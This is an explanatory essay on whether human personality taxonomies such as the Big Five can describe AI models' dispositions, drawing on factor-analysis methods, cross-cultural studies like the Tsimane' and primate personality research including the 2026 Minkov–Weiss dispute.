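# Are human trait taxonomies the right tools for describing the dispositions of AI models?

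## What is a trait taxonomy, and what must it do to describe an AI model?

A trait taxonomy is a fixed set of broad dimensions meant to summarise how individuals differ. The best known is the Big Five, also called the Five-Factor Model, which psychologists developed to describe people. Its dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers have since applied it to chimpanzees, using ratings by zoo staff, and to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

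Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customers and is thinking of replacing it with another. Its staff have thousands of transcripts from both models. One apologises more often when a customer complains, and the other is quicker to admit that it does not know something. Each of these is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The staff could list hundreds of dispositions and still not know which model to choose. They need a few dimensions on which to compare the models, and they can either take an existing set (a top-down approach) or derive one from the models' behaviour (a bottom-up approach).

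Personality psychology had a similar problem before the Big Five. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) recalls that researchers at Berkeley alone used between 2 and 20 concepts to describe people. Scales often measured different things under the same name, or the same thing under different names. A shared taxonomy gave researchers a common vocabulary and let them study a few domains instead of thousands of separate attributes. A trait taxonomy summarises traits, which are dispositions that are fairly stable, show in many situations and differ between individuals.

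### How the Big Five was made

The Big Five grew out of studies of dictionary words. Its makers assumed that most of the personality characteristics that matter in social life have become words in everyday language, an idea called the lexical hypothesis. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. They classed about 4,500 of these as traits ("sociable"), and put the rest into three other groups: passing states ("afraid"), judgements of conduct ("worthy"), and a remainder that covered physical features and talents.

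In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced those 4,500 to 35 variables, because factor analysis of a longer list was then too expensive. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Cattell believed he had found 12. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Lewis Goldberg later checked whether the result depended on Cattell's short list. He had participants rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and in another study he collected self-ratings and peer ratings on 475 common ones. John and colleagues report that the same five factors appeared each time. Goldberg chose the name "Big Five" because each factor is very broad and covers many narrower traits.

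The factors still depend on which words researchers include. A Dutch team that left out words for intellect and talent found a fifth factor of unconventionality and rebelliousness, while a German team that included them found one of intellect. Two Italian teams started from the same vocabulary and found different factors. Using the five dimensions therefore means accepting earlier researchers' decisions about which words describe personality.

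Researchers also have to check the words against data about people. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, grouped 2,818 trait adjectives using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a word as a list of numbers. The six resulting clusters did not match the Big Five. The tightest cluster included "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unlikable", which share a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning. Bouguettaya and Stuart interpreted the result as weak support for the lexical hypothesis. The finding may be narrower than that, because words can be close in meaning even when the qualities they describe don't occur together in people. Earlier work with a similar method also recovered three of the five factors.

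### A factor analysis of six adjectives

An invented example shows the step from ratings to factors. Five hundred people each rate one acquaintance on six adjectives, and a researcher computes how strongly each pair of ratings correlates across the 500 acquaintances:

| | Talkative | Outgoing | Energetic | Orderly | Thorough | Punctual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 1 | | | | | |
| Outgoing | 0.72 | 1 | | | | |
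| Energetic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1 | | | |
| Orderly | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | | |
| Thorough | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1 | |
| Punctual | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The first three words go together, and so do the last three. Knowing that someone is talkative reveals nothing about whether that person is orderly. Two uncorrelated factors reproduce the whole table:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
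| Talkative | 0.9 | 0 |
| Outgoing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Energetic | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Orderly | 0 | 0.9 |
| Thorough | 0 | 0.8 |
| Punctual | 0 | 0.7 |

These numbers are loadings, which express how strongly a measure is tied to a factor, usually on a scale from -1 to 1. Multiplying two words' loadings on each factor and adding the products recovers the correlation between the words. For talkative and outgoing, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.72, and for energetic and orderly it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Adding the squares of a word's loadings gives the share of the differences in its ratings that the factors account for, which is 81 per cent for talkative and 36 + 9 = 45 per cent for energetic.

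Two steps still require judgement. First, researchers choose among sets of loadings that reproduce the same correlations equally well, usually preferring the set in which each word loads high on one factor and near zero on the rest. Second, they name the factors, because the calculation doesn't produce names. "Sociability" and "diligence" would suit the factors here.

### Factors describe differences within a population

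If all 500 acquaintances were equally orderly, thorough and punctual, the second factor would disappear because there would be no differences for it to summarise, even if they were all extremely diligent. Likewise, a disposition that all the language models in a comparison share to the same degree will produce no factor, however much it matters to users.

A factor is a pattern in how members of a population differ, so it would be a mistake to read the Big Five as five parts inside each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that differences in a trait may cause differences in test scores between people, but that the same model does not apply to the individual person. A claim about causes within a person requires a model of processes within that person. Weinberger objected that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within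 individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) and granted that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Whoever is right, data on differences between people do not test those assumptions.

Patterns between people can differ from patterns within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a review of the branches of psychology, describes a study in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between individuals. Followed over time, some individuals showed no such link, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa hold a rival view of the Big Five. They treat the five dimensions as causal dispositions with a biological basis, and point to the substantial heritability of all five. That argument rests on genetic evidence about people, so it does not carry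 over to AI models, which have no genes.

### What the data are, and how to check them

Evidence about traits comes in three main kinds. A self-report is what a subject says about itself, for example by agreeing that it "is talkative". A rating is what an observer says about the subject. A behavioural record is a record of what the subject did, such as how many conversations it had in a day. The three can agree. For example, when researchers monitored students' daily lives, those who scored high on extraversion had more conversations and spent less time alone.

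An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results across its items or from one occasion to the next. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of consistency across items. In its standardised form it equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of items and *r* is their average correlation. For the three items talkative, outgoing and energetic, *r* is 0.58 and alpha is 0.81, above the conventional minimum of 0.70.

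An instrument must also be valid, meaning that it measures what its users intend. If "agree" is the extraverted answer to every item, a respondent who agrees with everything gets a high and perfectly repeatable extraversion score that has nothing to do with extraversion. Such a respondent has a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one option label, whatever the item says. Test makers therefore include reverse-scored items such as "is shy", but *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often agree with both an item and its opposite.

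To compare two populations, a researcher also needs measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both. In a simplified formal version, Sühr and colleagues model the answers *X* as *λW* + *ε*, where *W* is the trait, *λ* the loadings and *ε* everything else that affects the answers. The test is invariant if *F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*), where *F* is the distribution of answers and *v* the group. This means that subjects with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

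Researchers test for this in stages. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same factors in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance further requires that subjects with equal traits have the same baseline on each item. Without scalar invariance, a difference between two groups' average scores may come from the items rather than the trait. According to *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia*, a short Big Five questionnaire given in 19 countries showed good configural invariance and acceptable metric invariance, but fell short of full scalar invariance.

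A looser check is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two factors' loadings are. If *x* and *y* are the loadings of the same items in two populations, the coefficient is Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² Σ*y*²). By a common rule of thumb, two factors count as equal if the coefficient is 0.95 or more, and as fairly similar if it is 0.85 to 0.94. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* reports that other limits between 0.80 and 0.95 have also been proposed.

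The index can stay high even when a single word changes what it indicates, so a low value means that a great deal has changed. If "energetic" loaded 0.2 on sociability and 0.7 on diligence in a second population, while the other five words kept their loadings, it would now mainly indicate diligence instead of sociability. The coefficients would still be 0.96 and 0.97, so both factors would pass as equal.

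### The Tsimane' of Bolivia

The Big Five can fail to transfer even from one group of people to another. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues tested it on the Tsimane', who live by foraging and small-scale farming in the Bolivian lowlands. An interviewer read a translated 43-item Big Five questionnaire to 632 adults, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling. Spouses rated another 430 Tsimane'.

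The five factors did not appear. Internal consistency (alpha) ranged from 0.31 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Average congruence with a sample of American college students was 0.62, below the benchmark of 0.90, and for the spouses' ratings it was 0.56. Schooling and fluency in Spanish made no clear difference. Removing the reverse-scored items raised average congruence to 0.76, which suggests some response bias, but correcting directly for the tendency to agree did not improve the results.

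Gurven and colleagues did find two consistent factors, which they interpreted as prosociality and industriousness. "Energetic" was strongly associated with hard work (0.72) but only weakly with sociability (0.19). "Reserved" and "talkative" both loaded positively on the prosocial factor, probably because the respondents took "reserved" to mean "not boasting". Among 34 people who answered again about a year later, scores on the prosocial factor correlated at 0.74 with their earlier scores, higher than for any of the Big Five.

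The interviewer also rated how shy each respondent seemed. Those ratings correlated at -0.58 with extraversion, but also at -0.50 with agreeableness and -0.51 with openness, so the questionnaire measured something real but did not separate the dimensions as intended. The interviewer had just heard the answers, which weakens this evidence.

The largest later study suggests that the questionnaire failed, rather than that the structure of personality was different. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) analysed surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) On a common set of 15 items, average congruence with American data was 0.73, while internet volunteers from 14 of the countries reached 0.90 on the same items. Interviewers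 contributed to the problem. Where the researchers assigned them at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9 per cent of the variation in scores in Kenya and 3 per cent in Colombia. The volunteers were also much better educated, but education is a less certain cause, because restricting part of the survey data to people with some college education left congruence unchanged.

It is hard to tell how far this explains the Tsimane' result. Surveys that used the full 44-item questionnaire averaged 0.67, not far above the Tsimane' figure. But a largely urban survey in Bolivia, also conducted face to face, reached 0.84 on the 15 items, so interviewing people in that country does not by itself eliminate the structure. Internet volunteers are also a poor substitute for people who mostly cannot read.

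Other researchers accept that the structure itself may vary. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* reports a suggestion that all five factors emerge only in sufficiently complex societies. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), including Gurven, reanalysed the Tsimane' data and reported a single general factor of social effectiveness, on which self-ratings and spouses' ratings overlapped. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* notes that the five-factor structure has also failed to replicate among the Ache of eastern Paraguay.

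### Three questions to keep apart

The dispute over the Tsimane' depends on two questions that researchers cannot separate with a single poor result. For a language model, a third question must be answered before either of these.

Applying the trait concept to a language model requires evidence that the model's dispositions are fairly stable, appear in many situations, and differ from those of other models. That the concept applies to people is rarely in doubt, and the formal definition of measurement invariance is already restricted to populations that have the trait.

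Even if the concept of a trait applies to AI models, the human dimensions may not. The Tsimane' may well have stable traits that group differently from those of American students. To find out whether models' traits also group differently, researchers have to look at how dispositions vary together across many models, starting from a pool of behaviours chosen without assuming the five factors.

A questionnaire can fail because of its wording, its format or respondents' tendency to agree with statements, even in a population that the human dimensions fit. It can also produce tidy, repeatable scores in a population they don't fit. Checking whether a questionnaire works therefore requires evidence from outside it, above all a record of what the subject does.

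## What happened when animals were rated on human trait words?

Researchers compare chimpanzees' personalities by asking people who know the animals to rate them. In *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (1997), the psychologists James King and A. J. Figueredo did this with words taken mostly from the Big Five. Researchers still disagree about what the study found.

In *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, Alexander Weiss (2017) describes how King built the questionnaire. King started with 41 adjectives from Lewis Goldberg's taxonomy of human trait words. He wanted words that covered as much of each of the five dimensions as possible, including both ends, and that could apply to a chimpanzee. He found none for low openness, because a word like "unimaginative" is hard to apply to an ape. He then added "clumsy"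 and "autistic", which came from descriptions of chimpanzee behaviour.

King also defined each word in one to three sentences describing how a chimpanzee behaves. A "fearful" chimpanzee, for example, reacts excessively to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. These definitions left raters less room to decide for themselves what a word meant.

Keepers, volunteers and researchers then rated 100 zoo chimpanzees on the 43 words. King and Figueredo reported an overall agreement between raters of 0.75, with values from 0.55 to 0.81 for individual adjectives. The reliability of a single rater's judgement was later estimated at only 0.32 on average, so the results depend on averaging several raters' scores.

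Factor analysis gave six factors, five of which resembled the Big Five. The largest factor, which King and Figueredo named dominance, combined words from several human dimensions in a way that suggested success in competition. "Fearful", a sign of neuroticism in people, indicated low dominance. The correlations among the words did not differ from zoo to zoo, and King and Figueredo concluded that they had found "profound similarities in the personality structure of humans and chimpanzees".

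One objection is that a questionnaire made of Big Five words will tend to produce the Big Five whatever animal is rated. The dominance factor partly answers this, because King had not chosen the words to produce it, so the human scheme did not fully determine the result. But it does not show how much the choice of words contributed to the other five factors, and no factor can appear for behaviour that the questionnaire leaves out. The raters might also have projected human patterns onto the animals, which researchers have to test separately.

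### What "lazy" means for a chimpanzee

Nine of the words loaded most highly on a factor other than their own in Goldberg's taxonomy. King and Figueredo discussed "lazy" as an example. In people it suggests irresponsibility and a preference for play over work, so it indicates low conscientiousness. Neither idea makes much sense for a chimpanzee. The raters probably used the word for lethargic animals, which would indicate low extraversion.

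Later data fit this explanation. In ratings of chimpanzees in Japan, "lazy" loaded -0.71 on extraversion and only -0.05 on conscientiousness. When Weiss gave the ape questionnaire to people, "lazy" loaded on conscientiousness instead.

Factor loadings alone cannot show why a word moves to a different factor. Raters may have used "lazy" in a narrower sense, or in its ordinary sense for a species in which idle animals also tend to be less sociable and playful. To tell which, researchers would have to record what the animals rated as lazy do. The same problem would arise with a language model. A user who calls a model lazy probably means that it gives short or unfinished answers, and we cannot infer from the word's human meaning which other dispositions go with that.

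### A review of twelve species

Two years later, *Personality Dimensions in Nonhuman Animals* (Gosling and John, 1999) reviewed 19 studies of personality factors in 12 species and sorted the factors into seven categories: the Big Five, dominance and activity. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared in the most species, followed by openness. Conscientiousness appeared as a separate dimension only in chimpanzees. There was modest evidence for a separate dominance dimension and scant evidence for a separate activity dimension.

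The review showed that many animals differ in ways that observers can describe with these headings. It is weaker evidence that species share the same dimensions, because Gosling and John chose the categories in advance, and two factors made up of different behaviours can both fit under "agreeableness".

The result for conscientiousness also depends on which questions earlier researchers asked. Weiss recalls that he and King were surprised to find no separate conscientiousness factor in orangutans. They suspected that their questionnaire lacked suitable items for a largely solitary animal and wrote new ones.

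### Target rotation

To test whether the chimpanzee factors were an accident of one sample, researchers had to compare factors from different samples. Many sets of loadings fit the same correlations, so two samples with the same structure can yield different-looking loadings. Target rotation, also called Procrustes rotation, removes that difference before the comparison.

The six adjectives from the earlier invented example can illustrate this. Suppose a second sample has exactly the same correlations, but the analysis returns another set of loadings:

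| | First sample (target) | Second sample, before rotation | Second sample, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.9, 0 | 0.72, 0.54 | 0.9, 0 |
| Outgoing | 0.8, 0 | 0.64, 0.48 | 0.8, 0 |
| Energetic | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| Orderly | 0, 0.9 | -0.54, 0.72 | 0, 0.9 |
| Thorough | 0, 0.8 | -0.48, 0.64 | 0, 0.8 |
| Punctual | 0, 0.7 | -0.42, 0.56 | 0, 0.7 |

Each cell gives a word's loadings on factors 1 and 2. Before rotation, the congruence coefficients between the two samples are 0.76 for factor 1 and 0.83 for factor 2. Both are below 0.85, so a researcher who skipped the rotation would conclude that neither factor had replicated.

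The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the loadings from one sample as the target, *B*. The loadings from the other sample are *L*.
2. Find the rotation *T* that brings *L* as close as possible to *B*, by minimising the sum of the squared differences between *LT* and *B*. The axes must stay at right angles (*T*ᵀ*T* = *I*), and the same rotation applies to every word. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition *L*ᵀ*B* = *UDV*ᵀ, which gives *T* = *UV*ᵀ.
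3. Compute congruence coefficients between *LT* and *B* for each factor, for each item and for the whole table.

In the example, a word's new loading on factor 1 is 0.8 times its old loading on factor 1 plus 0.6 times its old loading on factor 2. For "talkative", this is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.9. A word's new loading on factor 2 is -0.6 times its old loading on factor 1 plus 0.8 times its old loading on factor 2, which is 0 for "talkative". After rotation, every coefficient is 1.

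The procedure looks for the best match between two samples, so it makes them look as similar as possible. Keeping the axes at right angles limits this effect, as does applying the same rotation to every word, which prevents any word from moving independently. But the target may contain errors, particularly when it comes from only 100 animals.

### Which factors came back

King, Weiss and Farmer (2005), in *A chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) analogue of cross-national generalization of personality structure*, tested the 1997 result on 74 chimpanzees from zoos and 43 from a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. Most of the sanctuary's questionnaires were in French. After target rotation, dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness closely matched the original factors. Neuroticism and openness did not, although the words that loaded highest on them were appropriate.

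The largest change of raters came in Japan, where 46 staff members at zoos, research institutes and a sanctuary rated 146 chimpanzees on a translated questionnaire. Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Chimpanzee Personality and Subjective Well-Being in Japan*, reported these congruences with the 1997 factors:

| Factor | Congruence |
|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.89 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 |
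| Conscientiousness | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.69 |
| Openness | 0.71 |

The first four count as fairly similar, and none counts as equal. The coefficient for the whole structure was 0.85, well above the congruence between the Tsimane' and American students, though the studies used different questionnaires and the Tsimane' rated themselves. Experienced staff apparently describe chimpanzees more consistently across languages than people from two very different societies describe themselves on a Big Five form.

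The number of factors is less certain. In *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) analysed ratings of 174 chimpanzees at an American research centre on the same 43 words. A standard test, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data, indicated four. Latzman and colleagues extracted five, partly because human studies consistently find five, so the human taxonomy influenced the number of factors as well as the choice of words.

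### Why neuroticism and openness went missing

Neuroticism and openness also failed to replicate between two separate groups of zoo chimpanzees, so neither the setting nor the raters' culture can fully explain the failures. Weiss attributed them to a shortage of items. King had chosen seven words for neuroticism and four for openness, but many loaded on the broad dominance factor instead. That left three words to define neuroticism and two for openness, which is too few for a stable factor.

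King and Weiss responded by adding the items "anxious", "vulnerable" and "cool" for neuroticism, and "curious", "conventional", "individualistic", "innovative" and "unperceptive" for openness. They also added three items for low conscientiousness.

The new items gave mixed results in the Japanese sample, where Weiss and colleagues assigned each one to the factor that best accounted for it. Only "cool" went to neuroticism, while "anxious" and "vulnerable" indicated low dominance. "Curious" and "innovative" went to openness, but the other three openness items went to other factors. The enlarged openness scale was very internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.92, but its four items were "inquisitive", "inventive", "curious" and "innovative". These are nearly two pairs of synonyms, so the scale may measure curiosity rather than anything as broad as human openness.

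Researchers using other questionnaires have since found both missing factors in chimpanzees, so a factor can be absent because of a fault in the questionnaire. But researchers who keep adding items until an expected factor appears may eventually create it. King and Weiss's new items could at least load on other factors, and most of those for neuroticism and openness did.

Data from wild chimpanzees suggest that a shortage of items does not explain every missing factor. In *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (2017), Weiss, Wilson and colleagues obtained ratings of 128 chimpanzees in Tanzania on only 24 items, and the resulting factors barely resembled the earlier ones. To test whether the shorter questionnaire was the reason, Weiss used all 54 items for 40 wild chimpanzees in Uganda in *Personality Structure in Wild Eastern Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii)*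 (2025). He found dominance, disagreeableness, openness and extraversion, but not conscientiousness or neuroticism, even though the analysis included 12 of the 14 conscientiousness items and all four neuroticism items. "Stable" and "cool", which had indicated low neuroticism in Japan, loaded 0.92 and 0.89 on dominance.

Weiss suggests that observers who follow wild animals may miss subtle differences that keepers see every day, or that the Ugandan population may really differ. The sample was also small, with fewer animals than items, and the average reliability of a single rater was only 0.15. The study cannot show that wild chimpanzees lack conscientiousness, but the earlier explanation, that there were too few items, does not apply here.

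### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 Minkov challenged this work in *The Human Five Factor Personality Model Is Not Appropriate for Describing Great Ape Personality*. He noted that researchers have not convincingly detected many parts of the human dimensions, such as aesthetics, modesty and dutifulness, in animals. He then counted how many items loaded most highly on the same factor in humans and in great apes. Just under half did at best, and often only about a third. Results also differed between ape species and between studies of the same species. Minkov concluded that neither the Big Five as a whole nor any of its dimensions is suitable for nonhuman animals.

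Weiss (2026), whose own studies were among those criticised, replied in November with *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, arguing that Minkov was attacking a claim nobody had made. Minkov had quoted King and Figueredo as finding factors "consistent with the human Big Five", but in the same passage they acknowledged that nine items did not fit the human pattern, and they discussed "lazy". He had also quoted a statement that "the human model" had succeeded with primates. In Weiss (2017), *A human model for primate personality*, that phrase refers to the general idea that many correlated measures reflect a few underlying dimensions, not to the Big Five.

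Weiss is right about both quotations, but his conclusion that comparing ape loadings with human ones is irrelevant does not follow. King and Figueredo claimed profound similarities, so it is reasonable to ask how large they are. The more important question is whether Minkov's count is a good way to measure them.

The item "cool" shows how the count can go wrong. Minkov treated it as a sign of low extraversion because it means aloof in many human taxonomies. But the ape questionnaire defines a cool animal as "usually undisturbed, assured, and calm", which describes low neuroticism. The item loaded on neuroticism in chimpanzees and orangutans, as Weiss had intended, but Minkov recorded this as a mismatch. Mountain gorillas and bonobos have no neuroticism factor, and in those species "cool" loaded with related words such as "stable".

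For "bullying", Minkov compared four chimpanzee studies and reported no overlap. Two of the four had not included the word. Weiss left out one of these and added four studies that Minkov had omitted:

| Chimpanzee study | Where "bullying" loaded |
|---|---|
| American zoos, 1997 | Dominance |
| Zoos and Congo sanctuary, 2005 | Dominance |
| Zoos and American research centre, 2007 | Dominance |
| Dutton, 2008 | Not asked, but "motivated to dominate" loaded on dominance |
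| Japan, 2009 | Dominance |
| Freeman and colleagues, 2013 | Neuroticism, and also dominance |
| Wild chimpanzees in Uganda, 2025 | Disagreeableness |

Weiss calculates the overlap as four, five or six out of seven (57, 71 or 86 per cent), depending on how one counts the studies by Dutton and by Freeman and colleagues. The lowest figure counts Dutton's study as a disagreement, although it had no item on bullying. Without that study, the overlap is four or five out of six. The loading on dominance in the 2013 study was also negative. Weiss thinks this may be a printing or reporting error, because another analysis in the same study gave the expected sign.

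Weiss's count also has a weakness. In the Japanese data, "bullying" loaded 0.57 on dominance and -0.59 on conscientiousness. Minkov's rule places a word on the factor where its loading is largest in absolute value, which here is conscientiousness, so this study would not count as a match either.

This supports Weiss's most important objection. Counting by highest loading assumes that each item belongs to a single factor, but many items have substantial loadings on two, so a difference of 0.02 can decide whether an item matches. Target rotation uses all of an item's loadings, and by that method the congruence of "bullying" with its 1997 pattern was 0.96 in Japan. Across the comparisons Weiss cites from 2005, 2007 and 2009, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. Even in the invented example above, where the two samples have identical correlations, a count before rotation would show a mismatch for "energetic".

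These high figures come from comparing chimpanzees with other chimpanzees. They are good evidence against Minkov's claim that studies of one species do not agree, at least for the four factors that replicated, but they do not test his comparison with humans. *Personality in Bonobos* (2015) used target rotation to compare two species and found a fair degree of similarity between the overall personality structures of bonobos and chimpanzees.

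For humans, Weiss relies mainly on his study of people rated on the ape questionnaire. Ten items formed a conscientiousness factor that agreed with established human measures, and seven of those ten also indicated conscientiousness in chimpanzees. But "impulsive", "defiant", "irritable", "jealous" and "predictable" belonged to conscientiousness in chimpanzees and to other factors in humans. Weiss also reports in *Dominance in Human Personality Space and Hominoid Phylogeny* that humans lack a dominance factor like that of the great apes.

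Weiss and Minkov agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Weiss accepts that personality structure differs between species and that the original questionnaire measured neuroticism and openness poorly. Minkov accepts that some narrow traits have rough equivalents in all the great apes. They disagree about whether a partial resemblance justifies using the human trait names.

### Factor names as hypotheses

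Weiss defends the names by comparing "extraversion" to "forelimb". Biologists call an arm, a wing and a flipper forelimbs without implying that they are identical. He calls the names hypotheses, which later evidence may overturn. For example, he and his colleagues called similar factors "dominance" in chimpanzees and "assertiveness" in bonobos, and Weiss has said that one or both names should change if the factors turn out to have the same function.

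If the chimpanzee factor resembles human conscientiousness, it should predict persistence at a task. Chimpanzees who scored higher on it did engage more with a touchscreen learning task and were less likely to drop out. This is strong evidence because it compares ratings with a behavioural record. Ratings of well-being are weaker evidence. In Japan, chimpanzees rated as more extraverted and less neurotic were also rated as happier, as in people, but mostly the same staff made both sets of ratings, so their general impression of an animal could have produced the correlation.

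The forelimb comparison also depends on common descent. Biologists have independent grounds for treating a wing and an arm as versions of the same structure, and chimpanzees and humans have a recent common ancestor. A language model has no such ancestor and resembles people because of the text it was trained on, so a human trait name for one of its factors needs support from the model's own behaviour.

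### Would single facets be better?

Minkov proposes that researchers compare species on single, simple facets rather than broad dimensions. A facet is a narrower trait within a dimension, such as activity within extraversion. He would use only facets with rough equivalents in all great apes, and he notes that prototypes of some have appeared even in studies of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

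A clear advantage of the proposal is that comparing how active two species are does not assume that activity goes with sociability in both. In the Ugandan study, for example, the extraversion factor had only two main items, "active" and "solitary", while "playful", "sociable" and "friendly" all loaded most strongly on other factors. Anyone who read that factor as human extraversion would have assumed it covered more traits than it did.

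Narrow facets would not solve the problem of meaning, though, because even single words such as "lazy" and "cool" indicated different things in different species. Each facet would still need to be defined in terms of behaviour and checked in every species.

Facets are also harder to measure reliably with few items. In Japan, the average reliability of a single adjective was 0.54 even after averaging several raters' scores, while the reliability of whole factors ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. Researchers could write several items for each facet, but the questionnaire would grow quickly.

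A more basic limitation is that Minkov's facets come from the human model. King and Figueredo's largest factor combined words from several human dimensions, and a list of separate human facets would not show that these traits vary together in chimpanzees. Facets are therefore safer for comparing species, but to summarise how individuals of a single species differ, researchers still need to find out which of its traits vary together.

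## Which dimensions turned out to belong to particular species, and how were they found?

A species-specific dimension is a factor that appears in one species or group of species and is absent, or made up of different behaviours, in others. The chimpanzee dominance factor was an early example. Researchers have since used the same ape questionnaire for bonobos, gorillas and monkeys, and found the human dimensions rearranged in each. Others object that a list of human trait words can miss traits that people don't have, and have looked for dimensions in other ways.

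### Bonobos

For *Personality in Bonobos*, keepers and researchers rated 154 bonobos on all 54 items of the questionnaire. This was about 80 per cent of the captive population in Europe and the United States. The analysis gave six factors:

| Factor | Words with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Independent (0.71), dominant (0.68), anxious (-0.81), timid (-0.76), fearful (-0.75) |
| Conscientiousness | Gentle (0.67), bullying (-0.76), aggressive (-0.75), stingy (-0.72) |
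| Openness | Active (0.77), playful (0.73), inquisitive (0.68), conventional (-0.61) |
| Attentiveness | Intelligent (0.68), disorganized (-0.71), clumsy (-0.68), thoughtless (-0.68) |
| Agreeableness | Friendly (0.71), affectionate (0.71), protective (0.70) |
| Extraversion | Solitary (-0.67), depressed (-0.67), autistic (-0.43), individualistic (-0.43) |

The questionnaire included the words that King and Weiss had added for neuroticism, but no neuroticism factor appeared. "Anxious", "timid", "fearful" and "vulnerable" all indicated low assertiveness, and "depressed" was grouped with "solitary". Bonobos differ in how anxious they are, but in this sample the anxious animals also tended to be submissive, so anxiety did not form a separate dimension.

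In bonobos, the traits that make up human conscientiousness split into two factors. One, also called conscientiousness, covers restraint towards others, and the other, attentiveness, covers concentration, so a bonobo can be gentle but easily distracted. In chimpanzees, words for concentration indicate both high dominance and high conscientiousness. After target rotation, the congruence between bonobos and three chimpanzee samples was 0.92 to 0.96 for conscientiousness, but only 0.66 to 0.79 for attentiveness and 0.69 to 0.85 for extraversion.

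*Personality in Bonobos* suggests that bonobos and chimpanzees inherited their shared dimensions from a common ancestor that lived about a million years ago, and that attentiveness and bonobo extraversion evolved later. It notes that the sample was small for a factor analysis, but that the pattern was the same for all three groups of chimpanzees. This is weaker support than it seems, because the bonobos were the same animals each time, so any peculiarity of that sample would show up in all three comparisons.

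Not every factor was stable enough to count as a trait. Raters assessed 42 of the bonobos again after an average of 5.6 years. Repeatability was 0.62 for assertiveness but only 0.17 for agreeableness, which was not statistically significant.

### Mountain gorillas

Wild mountain gorillas have even fewer dimensions. In *Personality dimensions and their behavioral correlates in wild virunga mountain gorillas*, Eckardt, Steklis and colleagues (2015) analysed ratings of 116 animals in Rwanda on the 54 items and found four dimensions: dominance, openness, sociability and "proto-agreeableness". Eight raters made 556 ratings over seven months, according to the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund (2015).

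Neither neuroticism nor conscientiousness formed a dimension. As in bonobos, "active" and "playful" belonged to openness. Sociability included words that indicate agreeableness in people. Proto-agreeableness partly overlapped with the bonobo factor that contrasts gentle animals with aggressive ones.

Eckardt and colleagues also had long-term records of what the gorillas did, which observers had collected independently of the ratings. Each dimension correlated with a behaviour that they had predicted:

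| Dimension | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Strength in the dominance hierarchy |
| Openness | Time spent playing |
| Sociability | How often the gorilla approached others |
| Proto-agreeableness | How often it intervened in conflicts within the group |

These correlations with behaviour make it unlikely that the dimensions exist only in the raters' minds. They don't show that the list is complete, because they can confirm only dimensions that the ratings have already produced.

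The lack of a neuroticism factor may not hold for all gorillas. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates*, a review, lists a study of lifespan in western gorillas in zoos, in which researchers scored the animals on neuroticism. The difference could come from the species or from the zoo setting.

### Capuchins

Brown capuchins, which are South American monkeys, are more distantly related to humans than bonobos are, but they resemble humans more in having a neuroticism dimension. Morton, Lee and colleagues (2013) reported this in *Personality structure in brown capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)* and found that the dimension overlaps particularly with chimpanzee neuroticism. The other four dimensions are assertiveness, openness, sociability and attentiveness. *Facial Width-To-Height Ratio Relates to Alpha Status and Assertive Personality* reports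 that the sample was 127 monkeys, again rated on 54 items, and that sociability scores predicted how much time a monkey spent close to others up to a year later.

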